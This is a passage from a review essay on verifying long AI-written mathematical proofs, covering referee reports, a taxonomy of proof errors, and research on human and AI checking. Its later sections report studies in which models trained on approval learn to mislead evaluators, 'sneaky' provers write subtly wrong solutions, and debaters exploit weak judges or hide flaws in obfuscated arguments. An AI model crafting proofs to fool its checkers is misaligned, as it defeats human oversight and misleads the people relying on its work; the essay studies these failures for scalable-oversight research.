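Sienicki and Sienicki later examined 18 reports on the results, one to three for each, and concluded that no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained on record. They are not neutral, because they had written at least one of the reports themselves, but their article is unusually careful about how much each reviewer checked. One reviewer of the first result recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the theorem. Finding no error in a check like that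 is much weaker evidence than finding none after reconstructing the whole proof.

One reviewer reported an error that did not exist. The sixth result is about players who play many copies of a game at once. One condition in the proof requires that, if the players win every copy in a chosen set D, their average chance of losing a copy outside D is above a certain level. The manuscript writes losing as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may have had a counterexample. The auditors withdrew the objection after someone inspected the typeset manuscript.

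Errors like this lead readers to reject some correct proofs. They also show that an objection needs checking as much as a proof does, particularly when it depends on a single sign or symbol. The withdrawn objection would have looked convincing to anyone who read only the extracted text.

The eighth result is a sharp inequality that settles a conjecture of Ehrhart about volumes. Two reports agree that it has no confirmed error, but one recommends minor revisions, while the other recommends major revisions because several analytic passages are too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as "verification incomplete" and object to averaging the two recommendations. Their objection seems right, because "I found no error" and "I could not check this passage" do not contradict each other. A tally of favourable reports could easily count both as support for the proof.

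Later research supports some of the conclusions more directly. OpenAI's seventh result shows that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve even approximately. The mathematician Song has since published a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's conclusion if the definitions match. OpenAI's fourth result refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture. Zhou independently found a counterexample, so the conjecture would still be false if OpenAI's argument turned out to be flawed. But Zhou gives only a pair of examples, while OpenAI claims an infinite family. As with Kempe's theorem, support for a conclusion does not show that readers judged its proof well.

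Other mathematicians have used the construction in the third result to prove further theorems. This is better evidence about the proof itself, because they had to understand the construction to adapt it and might have noticed a serious flaw. They did not check every line, though, and could have reused a sound part of the argument without noticing a fault elsewhere.

### Proofs too long to referee

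OpenAI's 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September, claims that the motion of a fluid under an external force can break down in finite time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the accompanying Lean file at about 230,000 lines. Because of this file, mathematicians believed that the proof was worth understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Weeks later they were still trying to follow the argument, so their confidence in the theorem evidently did not come from seeing why each step followed. One team found that the file and the manuscript do not contain the same proof.

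Many mathematicians objected to publishing results in this way. Twenty-eight Fields medallists and more than 8,000 colleagues signed an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. The letter is mainly about the purpose of mathematics, but errors are also harder to notice in a proof that nobody has learned to follow.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 solved problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that many of them are over 100 pages long and that only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal code. The First Proof referees spent two days together on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, or about one and a half expert days per solution. At that rate, reviewing the 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100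 expert days if they were all that short, and several times as many at their actual length.

The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that three of the 722 manuscripts were soon withdrawn, leaving 719, and that none of the three had a Lean proof. This 0.4% withdrawal rate may understate the error rate, because a withdrawal requires someone to read a manuscript closely enough to find a serious problem, and many may not have had such a reader yet. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches 38 of the 372 groups for new techniques, lists independent verification and expert refereeing as future work.

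OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems but did not publish data on those the model failed to solve, so readers cannot tell how often it wrote a convincing but incorrect proof, or how OpenAI separated such proofs from the ones it released. If OpenAI relied mostly on formal checking to do this, the proofs without formal code could be correct much less often than the others.

OpenAI announced the 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, on 26 October. It initially gave the proof only to five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. They published it after about a month of criticism. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a critic of the announcement, describes the physicists' assessments of the central part as mostly checking that the Lean version matches the claims in ordinary language.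 It calls the assessments of two further parts "highly incomplete".

The critic mainly disputes the significance of the results. For instance, the post argues that one part has nothing to do with the Standard Model of particle physics, contrary to OpenAI's description, because it contains no Higgs field. The post does not identify an invalid step in the proof. The physicists did not claim to understand the proof fully, and the critic had only looked through it, so neither side's opinion is strong evidence about whether the proof is valid.

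In November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Instead of a conventional paper, he published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short explanatory note. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. These experts were vouching for a formal derivation, and there was hardly any informal proof that could have given readers a sense that it was valid.

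The announcement still set off a public argument about whom to believe. On the same day, a critic who describes herself as a graduate student in physics claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and accounts with large followings repeated the claim. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that experts think the proof has held up. Most people who shared the objection presumably could not judge the code or the criticism, so their agreement was not independent evidence of a flaw.

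Alpöge also posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean code. When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* described the proof in November, nobody had checked it independently, and he had not released its numerical part.

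## Which kinds of error escape readers

Readers can find Kempe's error only by considering his two colour swaps together. A reader who is good at noticing such errors might still trust a false citation, so sorting errors by what a reader has to do to notice them is useful.

| Kind of error | What the reader must do |
|---|---|
| False step | Check the line |
| Missing justification | Ask what is absent |
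| Missing case | Know the full list of cases |
| False or misapplied citation | Open the source |
| Shift in a term's meaning | Compare distant passages |
| Circularity | Trace what depends on what |
| Correct proof of a different statement | Return to the theorem |

### Seven ways to spoil a short proof

The product of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 6. For example, 7 × 8 × 9 is 504, or 6 × 84. A correct proof takes four sentences:

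> Among three consecutive integers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 2 and 3 both divide their product. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor above 1, 6 also divides the product.

The last sentence would be a false step if it were changed to "Whenever two numbers divide a third, so does their product, and therefore 6 divides it." This version reads at least as smoothly as the original, but the general rule is false, since 4 and 6 both divide 12 but their product, 24, does not. A cruder false step, such as "the middle number is always even", is easier to catch, because most readers will try 2, 3, 4.

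Shortening the last sentence to "Since 2 and 3 divide the product, so does 6" leaves out a justification. Many mathematicians would write it this way, and hardly anyone would pause at it. The missing step is easy to supply here (2 and 3 have no common factor), but "since 4 and 6 divide the number, so does 24" has the same form and is wrong.

The third sentence could omit a case: "If n = 3k, then 3 divides n, and if n = 3k + 1, then 3 divides n + 2, so 3 divides the product either way." The missing case is n = 3k + 2, where 3 divides n + 1. Because there are only three possible remainders, a reader who pauses at "either way" will probably notice the omission.

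The version with a false citation reads: "By Wilson's theorem, k! divides the product of any k consecutive integers. Take k = 3." (Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 3! is 6.) The claim about k! is true, but it is not Wilson's theorem, which states that a prime p divides (p − 1)! + 1. Readers who only half remember the theorem have no reason to question the citation. One First Proof solution likewise attributed a theorem to a source that does not contain it.

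A proof can shift the meaning of a term after defining it. For example, it might begin with the definition "A number divides a triple if it divides at least one of its three members" and continue, "2 divides every triple of consecutive integers, and so does 3. Since they have no common factor above 1, 6 divides every triple, and hence the product." By the definition, 6 does not divide the triple 2, 3, 4. But readers who have forgotten the definition will take "divides a triple" to mean "divides the product", which makes every later sentence true. The proof then reads smoothly, especially if the definition is several pages back.

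A circular version might read, "By Lemma 2, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 is a whole number, so the product is 6 times a whole number." If the proof of Lemma 2 relies on the theorem, the argument proves nothing. The circularity is easy to miss when the two passages are far apart, though obvious when they are next to each other.

The last version proves a different statement. When n = 1, the product is 6. Moving from n to n + 1 adds 3(n + 1)(n + 2), which is a multiple of 6 because n + 1 or n + 2 is even. This correctly shows that 6 divides the product for every positive integer n, but the theorem covers all integers, including zero and the negative numbers. The repair is short, since a run containing 0 has product 0 and a run of negative integers differs from a positive run only in sign. The error could also be called a missing case. Checking the proof line by line will not expose it, because the word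 that matters, "integers", is in the theorem.

The false general rule, the gap, the false citation, the shifted term and the different statement all read smoothly. The missing case is more noticeable, and how noticeable the circularity is depends on the proof's layout. These are judgements about invented examples, not test results. The theorem is true in every version, so looking for a counterexample to it would not reveal the error.

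### Invalid reasoning with a right answer

A correct final answer can make a flaw in the solution harder to notice. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with solutions to school-level word problems. In the study, 195 adults in the United States each solved three problems and graded nine solutions from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 meant the solution had no flaws, so it counts as acceptance.

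| Solution | Accepted as flawless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, right answer | 83.1% | – |
| Invalid reasoning, right answer | 25.5% | 3.3 |
| Invalid reasoning, wrong answer | 19.7% | 4.2 |

A participant's approval was reasonably good evidence of valid reasoning, and only slightly weaker when the answer was right anyway.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of error. Sun and colleagues made the invalid solutions with right answers by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, replacing the reasoning with a circular argument, or removing from the question a fact that the solution still used. The last kind resembles a correct proof of a different statement, because the solution answers the original question rather than the altered one.

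Participants were close to chance when a step was missing, accepting about half of those solutions. If the four kinds of error were equally common, participants accepted only about 17% of solutions with the other three kinds on average. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.7 for missing steps and 4.9 for the other three.

Some participants may have noticed a missing step and forgiven it. In one of the problems, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles, leaving out 40 − 15, which almost anyone can supply. Participants also had less guidance on missing steps, the kind of error they accepted most often. The grading instructions mentioned "logical leaps" as a fault, but the six sample gradings included a shuffled solution and one with a missing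 premise, and none with a missing step.

The undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's study showed the opposite pattern, accepting the proof with a gap less often than the circular one or the one with a false step. The study used only one proof of each kind, so this could be due to the particular proofs chosen. But the gap in that proof skipped the main difficulty of the theorem, while Henry's gap skipped a subtraction. Whether readers accept a proof probably depends more on how hard a gap is to fill than on whether there is one.

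The circular solutions may also have been unusually easy to catch because Sun and colleagues had an AI model write them in pompous academic language. One invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to explain why there are 20 trucks. Circular reasoning across two plainly written lemmas would lack this stylistic clue.

Each of the nine AI models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, yet they often accepted solutions that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Claude Fable 5 accepted 16.6% of these solutions, GPT-5 accepted 48.4%, and the older o1 accepted 74.8%. The models also judged solutions to harder competition problems that the human participants never saw, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the participants' results. Like the participants, the models did badly when a step was missing. DeepSeek R1 noted that Henry's solution never mentions the 15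 miles, but excused the omission by claiming that the student must have used the number internally.

A test on four smaller models provides direct evidence that a correct final answer was part of the reason models accepted flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that these models had accepted and replaced only the final answer with the next whole number. The models then reversed between 50% and 87% of their verdicts. The researchers did not run this test on people, but the belief-bias experiments suggest that a believable conclusion affects them in a similar way.

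### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers that experts have checked, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and the invented language Lojban. Some answers are correct and others are flawed. Most of the flawed ones have notes on what is wrong, so researchers can test whether a reader who rejects an answer has found the actual flaw.

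The dataset closest to mathematical proof has 95 questions. Each has a correct solution and a copy with an error that GPT-4 planted and the researchers reviewed and revised. The AI model o3-mini rejected 94 of the 95 flawed copies, but identified the planted error in only 75% of them. All but four of the flawed copies end in a wrong answer, so a model could reject them by solving the problem itself. This shortcut is rarely available with a proof, because the reader already knows what the conclusion should be. The dataset has no human results.

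Researchers asked two programmers to comment on AI-written arguments about whether a program works. The second programmer identified the same flaw as the first in 59.6% of cases where the argument reached the wrong verdict, but in 26.4% of cases where the verdict was right and the reasons were faulty. An argument with faulty reasons might, for example, correctly conclude that a program has a bug but blame the wrong line.

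This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to notice flaws when an argument's verdict is right. For most of the right-verdict arguments, only one programmer had reported any flaw, and Recchia and colleagues judged the other against that person's comment. The programmer who reported nothing may have seen the flaw and thought it trivial. The comparison also relied on an AI model to decide whether two comments described the same flaw. Even so, the researchers concluded from reading typical failures that programmers and models often missed subtle errors when the verdict was right.

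The programmers also found problems in the arguments for the right verdict in 323 of 648 cases. Recchia and colleagues do not sort flaws by the check that would expose them, so their results are better evidence about the effect of a right conclusion than about the seven kinds of error.

### Real and imagined errors in AI proofs of Euclid

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI systems make on their own. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what comes earlier in the book. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each with the proof in Thomas Heath's English translation.

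The judge looked for citations of later propositions, missing cases, unsupported claims, circular citations and steps that did not follow from the proposition cited. It was instructed to presume a proof valid unless it could document a defect. It flagged 18 proofs. A separate audit then checked whether the positions of points, lines and circles were consistent throughout each proof, and flagged 11 more. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26.

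All 11 proofs from the audit were among the confirmed errors, so 42% of the known errors had passed a check designed to test the logic. In such a proof, each step can look sound on its own even though no single figure satisfies all of them. The isosceles fallacy and Kempe's proof fail for a similar reason. Readers must compare passages to notice these errors, as with a shifted term, and the judge found them only when instructed to look for them.

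The three false alarms all concerned two propositions about square numbers. Heath's proofs also deal with cubes, which the statements given to the AI do not mention. The judge reported the absence of cubes from the AI proofs as a missing case. It should have checked the AI proofs against the theorem statements rather than against Heath's proofs. That check would have cleared these correct proofs, and it also exposes correct proofs of a different statement.

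The 26 confirmed errors amount to 1.9% of the proofs, but the true rate may be higher. The experts also read 18 randomly chosen proofs from the 371 that took a different route from Heath's, and found no errors. They did not sample the proofs that the judge thought followed his route, which were the majority. Li and colleagues do not break down the other 15 confirmed errors, so their study cannot show which kinds the judge tended to miss.

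### How length affects each kind

None of these studies compared how well readers detect errors in short and long versions of the same argument, so any claim about length is an inference from the work each check involves.

An alert reader should find a false step no harder to notice on page 90 than on page 2, because the evidence against it is on the line itself. Opening a cited source also takes the same effort however long the proof is, although a long proof usually has more citations to check. If the argument correctly proves a different statement, the reader can catch the error with one comparison, between the theorem and what the argument establishes. After a hundred pages, readers may forget the theorem's exact wording or not think to look back at it, but looking back takes little extra work.

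Missing justifications are probably somewhat harder to notice in longer proofs. In a four-sentence proof, a reader can see that a step has no reason given. In a long one, the reader may assume that an earlier lemma supplied the reason. How easily a reader notices a missing case depends less on the proof's length than on the number of cases. A reader can list the eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions, but ten conditions give 1,024.

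Shifts in meaning and incompatible steps should become much harder to notice as a proof gets longer. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. Readers don't need to compare every pair. To catch a shifted term, they can compare each use with the definition. But when steps conflict the way Kempe's did, there may be no definition to check against, and readers have to guess which pairs matter.

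Circularity also becomes harder to notice for someone reading from beginning to end, because the circle may pass through several lemmas. A program can rule out circular citations by checking that every result cites only earlier ones, as the one in the Euclid study did. This check would not catch a step that relies on the theorem without citing it, or a circle that runs through another paper.

AI writing may add to this work. In the Euclid study, Claude Opus 4.6 made nearly twice as many citations as Heath's text, and its citations pointed further back, by a median of 61 places in the order of the book compared with 38. Li and colleagues expect this to make the proofs harder to read, but they did not test readers.

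Dividing a long proof among several readers helps them catch false steps more than conflicts between steps. If five people each take 20 pages of a 100-page proof, someone still reads every line, so they can catch false steps as well as one tireless person could. But if two conflicting steps are on a random pair of different pages, there is about a four in five chance that the pages went to different people and nobody reads both.

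## Arguments optimised to convince, and aids for the reader

Readers miss some errors because of where they happen to fall in a proof. Training that rewards an AI system whenever a reader approves of its work can make such errors more common, because a flawed proof earns the reward only if the reader misses the flaw.

Suppose developers train a system on theorems it cannot prove. Half of its incorrect proofs contain a plainly false step, and readers accept 10% of those. The other half contain two steps that conflict across distant pages, and readers accept 60% of those, so the false acceptance rate is 35%. Because readers approve the second kind of error six times as often as the first, training makes it more common, and the false acceptance rate rises towards 60%. If readers accept 90% of correct proofs throughout, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.6 towards 1.5, even though they read as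 carefully as before.

Selection can have this effect even without training. Suppose a program writes 20 attempts at a proof and submits the first one that a checker accepts. If the checker accepts 5% of incorrect proofs, and its mistakes are independent, a program whose 20 attempts are all incorrect will still have one accepted 64% of the time.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the system to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

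In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that evaluators tended to write.

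Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators approve their answers more often. The table shows false acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
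| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer checking the programs the model wrote after training, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and their tangled structure made the fault hard to find by reading. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often than before training.

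These numbers are probably a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

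The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with people. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and co-authors. They say that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time cannot check a long article either.

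The corrected run suggests that training favours correct answers when the system can produce them and the reward depends on correctness. Judging a very long proof is closer to the original setup, in which the reward model never saw the passage. A reader who cannot take in 1,147 pages is in much the same position, and the system may also be unable to prove the theorem.

### Training solutions to be checkable

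Rewarding a system only for correct answers avoids the incentive to mislead, but gives it no reason to write readably. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school-level word problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

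The researchers then tried to train a large model to write checkable solutions, using a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge them. They prompt the large model to be either helpful or "sneaky". It earns a reward in the helpful role when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution, and in the sneaky role when it does so with an incorrect one. Each round begins with training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the incorrect ones that fooled earlier verifiers. With each round, the large model needs more training in the sneaky role to fool the new verifier.

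In the main human study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, even though the trained model solved far more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

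In a pilot with ten contractors, the sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain why their accuracy fell. If the result holds up, the same training produces a model that can write either clear, correct solutions or subtly incorrect ones, depending only on the prompt.

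Applying this method to research proofs would be difficult, because training requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues judged solutions by their final numerical answer, so a solution with invalid reasoning and the right answer counted as correct. A proof of a stated theorem has no final answer to compare, so someone would first have to label many proofs reliably.

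A later proposal, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), aims to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One finds the solution, and the other, the translator, rewrites it in a form that a weaker verifier can check. The translation must also be faithful, because a readable proof that makes a different argument is no evidence for the original solution. The paper leaves tests with human readers for future work.

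### Debate before a human judge

Another way to help a reader is to have a second AI system argue against the first. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The proposal relies on false claims being easier to refute than to defend. If one system presented Weber's invalid proof about primes, the other would only have to point out that the proof's claim about prime factors fails for 9. The judge could settle the debate by checking that number, without reading the rest of the proof.

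Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy is closer to reading a proof, because the reader normally hears only the author's side.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read an AI debate or questioned an AI consultant, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a consultant left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When participants voted in groups, with more confident members' votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

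These gains are real but modest. Judges were right 57.6% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and their test found no statistical evidence of a change (p = 1.0).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with mainstream beliefs were usually right, but consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

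Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests, however, that debate works best when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. Otherwise it does not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. A short proof resembles the second case, since a mathematician can read all of it. A proof of several hundred pages may be closer to the first, because the debaters can quote passages that the judge would never have reached.

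In one of the less reassuring studies that Carro and colleagues mention, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods of supervising a stronger system, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

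### A false argument with no suspicious step

Debate works well if the honest side can point to the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a failure they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that must be wrong somewhere, but neither side can say where.

The number 30,031 from Euclid's proof shows how this can happen. It equals 59 × 509, but suppose a debater claims that it is prime. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 173 here. The debater can therefore support the claim by asserting, for each of the 40 primes up to 173, that it does not divide 30,031. Of these 40 assertions, only the one about 59 is false.

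The honest opponent knows that 30,031 is not prime, because a quick test based on a theorem of Fermat's can show this without finding a factor. But the opponent does not know which of the 40 claims is false. If they all seem equally suspect, each is 97.5% likely to be true. A judge who rejects a step only when it is more than 5% likely to be wrong will reject none of them, although the conclusion is certainly false. A judge who checks one claim at random will miss the false one 39 times out of 40.

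The judge can't solve this by distrusting all such arguments, because some are correct. For example, 30,029 is prime, and the proof by division uses the same 40 primes. A dishonest opponent can still object that one of those primes must divide 30,029, without saying which. To a judge who can check only a few divisions, the two debates look the same, so the judge will either reject the correct proof along with the incorrect one or accept both.

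In this example, the opponent could do all 40 divisions, or show the judge the test. A number with several hundred digits would have far too many possible factors to try, and most mathematical claims have no quick test to show the judge. Researchers disagree about how often the problem would arise in practice. Recchia and colleagues list it among several pressures towards questionable arguments that seem likely to get worse as questions get harder.

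A reader can feel sure that each of 40 claims is valid and still be wrong about one, so the sense of validity does not help the reader find the error. Long proofs already carry this risk when errors are accidental, and an author who is trying to convince the reader could increase it by dividing the argument until every step looks correct.

### Giving probabilities when nobody can find the error

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can check.

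For the false claim about 30,031, the estimator can assign each of the 40 smaller claims a 97.5% probability of being true and state that one of them is false. A prover that cannot identify the false one has no better estimates. It could correctly object that 97.5% is too low for the claim about 7, but without more information about that claim, betting on it at those odds gains nothing on average. The estimator can therefore win without identifying 59 as the factor.

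The proposal comes with a mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The judge is reliable about the smallest claims.
- Training actually leads the systems to their best strategies.
- The honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

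The third assumption is a serious restriction for proofs. The argument that 30,029 is prime is correct but not stable. Lowering each of the 40 probabilities from 100% to 97.5% leaves room for one false claim, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. The same is true of any long proof that fails if a single step fails. An honest prover would need an argument with some redundancy, such as several independent routes to the result, and many correct proofs don't have that.

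According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most research on verifying AI output either uses verification for training or assumes that whoever checks the output does so correctly. The experiments on readers suggest that assuming correct checking is reasonable when the error is a false statement on its own line, but less reasonable when it is a missing step.

### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

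A list of possible errors may help a reader even without a whole debate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a system that produces such a list and then checks it. One AI model reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, and proposes errors at every level. Another checks each proposed error separately against the full solution and classifies it as serious, minor or imaginary. The system rejects a solution if it confirms at least one serious error.

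The design assumes that confirming a proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. To test this, Nie and colleagues gave the same AI model both tasks, using 94 solutions to First Proof problems. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

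The two scores are not quite comparable. People decided which solutions were valid, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were serious. An AI judge may agree more readily with another AI model than with people. The score of 0.90 also leaves out errors that nobody proposed, and finding those is often the harder part of reading a proof.

Comparing complete systems avoids both problems. The next table gives false acceptance rates when each system may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The first method takes 16 separate verdicts on the whole solution and counts them as votes.

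| Test set | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| First Proof problems | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Separating the two tasks helped, but even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid research-level solutions. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, so stronger ones might do better. They also set the rejection thresholds using the test solutions, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

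The improvement on First Proof problems is still useful to an expert with limited time. If one manuscript in ten is correct, the expert must read about seven manuscripts for each correct one after voting, and about five after OSVerify without extra training. However, the incorrect manuscripts among those five have already passed a search for errors, so the expert may find their errors harder to spot than those in the average incorrect proof.

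Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, now with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that claim to solve central problems in their fields. It reported mathematical mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision. None of the 11 papers was correct as written by the strictest standard, though all of them might count as correct on Avigad's looser version of the standard view. The researchers do not say how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

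### Whether a proposed error helps people too

Both of OSVerify's judges are AI models, so its results don't show that people also find it easier to confirm an error than to judge a proof. Some evidence suggests that they do. Heawood's map let any careful reader see the error that mathematicians had missed in Kempe's proof. Alcock and Weber's students rejected a faulty argument much more often when someone asked them about the step that failed. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in text summaries, though finding such flaws takes much less expertise than checking a proof.

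Nie and colleagues found another example while preparing one of their test sets. Experts with doctoral-level training had marked every step as correct in 42 of its 200 solutions, but five of the 42 turned out to be invalid on re-examination, which a human expert confirmed. One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and claimed that every cut must run all the way across. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two smaller squares below refutes this, since the vertical cut stops halfway. Almost anyone can check this counterexample, even though the experts missed the error.

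Confirming an objection can also be hard, as Voevodsky found with Simpson's counterexample. And an objection can look convincing but be wrong, like the one the dropped bar caused in a report on OpenAI's results.

Mistaken objections matter more as proofs get longer, because a longer proof attracts more of them. Suppose a reader wrongly confirms 10% of mistaken objections, and an AI system raises 20 of them against a correct proof. If the reader's errors are independent, the reader will confirm at least one objection, and so reject the proof, 88% of the time. To keep that figure below 20%, the reader could wrongly confirm only about 1% of mistaken objections.

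The experiment that compares plain proofs with marked copies could test this directly if written objections replaced the marks. Half the objections would identify an error the experimenters had planted, and half would be plausible but mistaken objections to a correct proof.

Developers would also have to train the system to raise objections that identify real errors. If they reward it whenever a reader accepts an objection, a mistaken objection that the reader cannot answer earns the same reward as a correct one, and the system can learn to mislead readers about correct proofs. Planted errors also help here, because developers can reward the system for finding them, whether or not a reader is convinced.

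## What machine checking settles and what it leaves to readers

Debates and lists of possible errors still leave a reader to decide which side is right. A proof assistant such as Lean instead checks every step against fixed rules, so neither the proof's length nor the quality of its writing affects the result. That result is close to conclusive, but it covers less than many readers assume.

### What Lean certifies

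Take the theorem that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive integers. Checking it in Lean involves four steps:

1. The author chooses definitions. For familiar notions such as "integer" and "divides", these come from Lean's shared library.
2. The author states the theorem in Lean's language: for every integer n, 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2).
3. The author writes a proof as code, often using commands that fill in routine steps.
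4. Lean expands this code into a full derivation and passes it to a small checking program, the kernel, which accepts it only if every step follows a rule.

When a proof checker accepts a derivation, it means that the statement follows from the definitions and whatever axioms the derivation uses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that if the derivation uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Readers don't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

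The kernel's verdict leaves open:

- whether the proof relies on a placeholder or an extra axiom;
- whether the formal statement means what the theorem says;
- whether an accompanying written proof makes the same argument.

For example, if the author writes "natural number" instead of "integer" in step 2, Lean can accept a valid proof that does not cover negative numbers.

### Placeholders that prove anything

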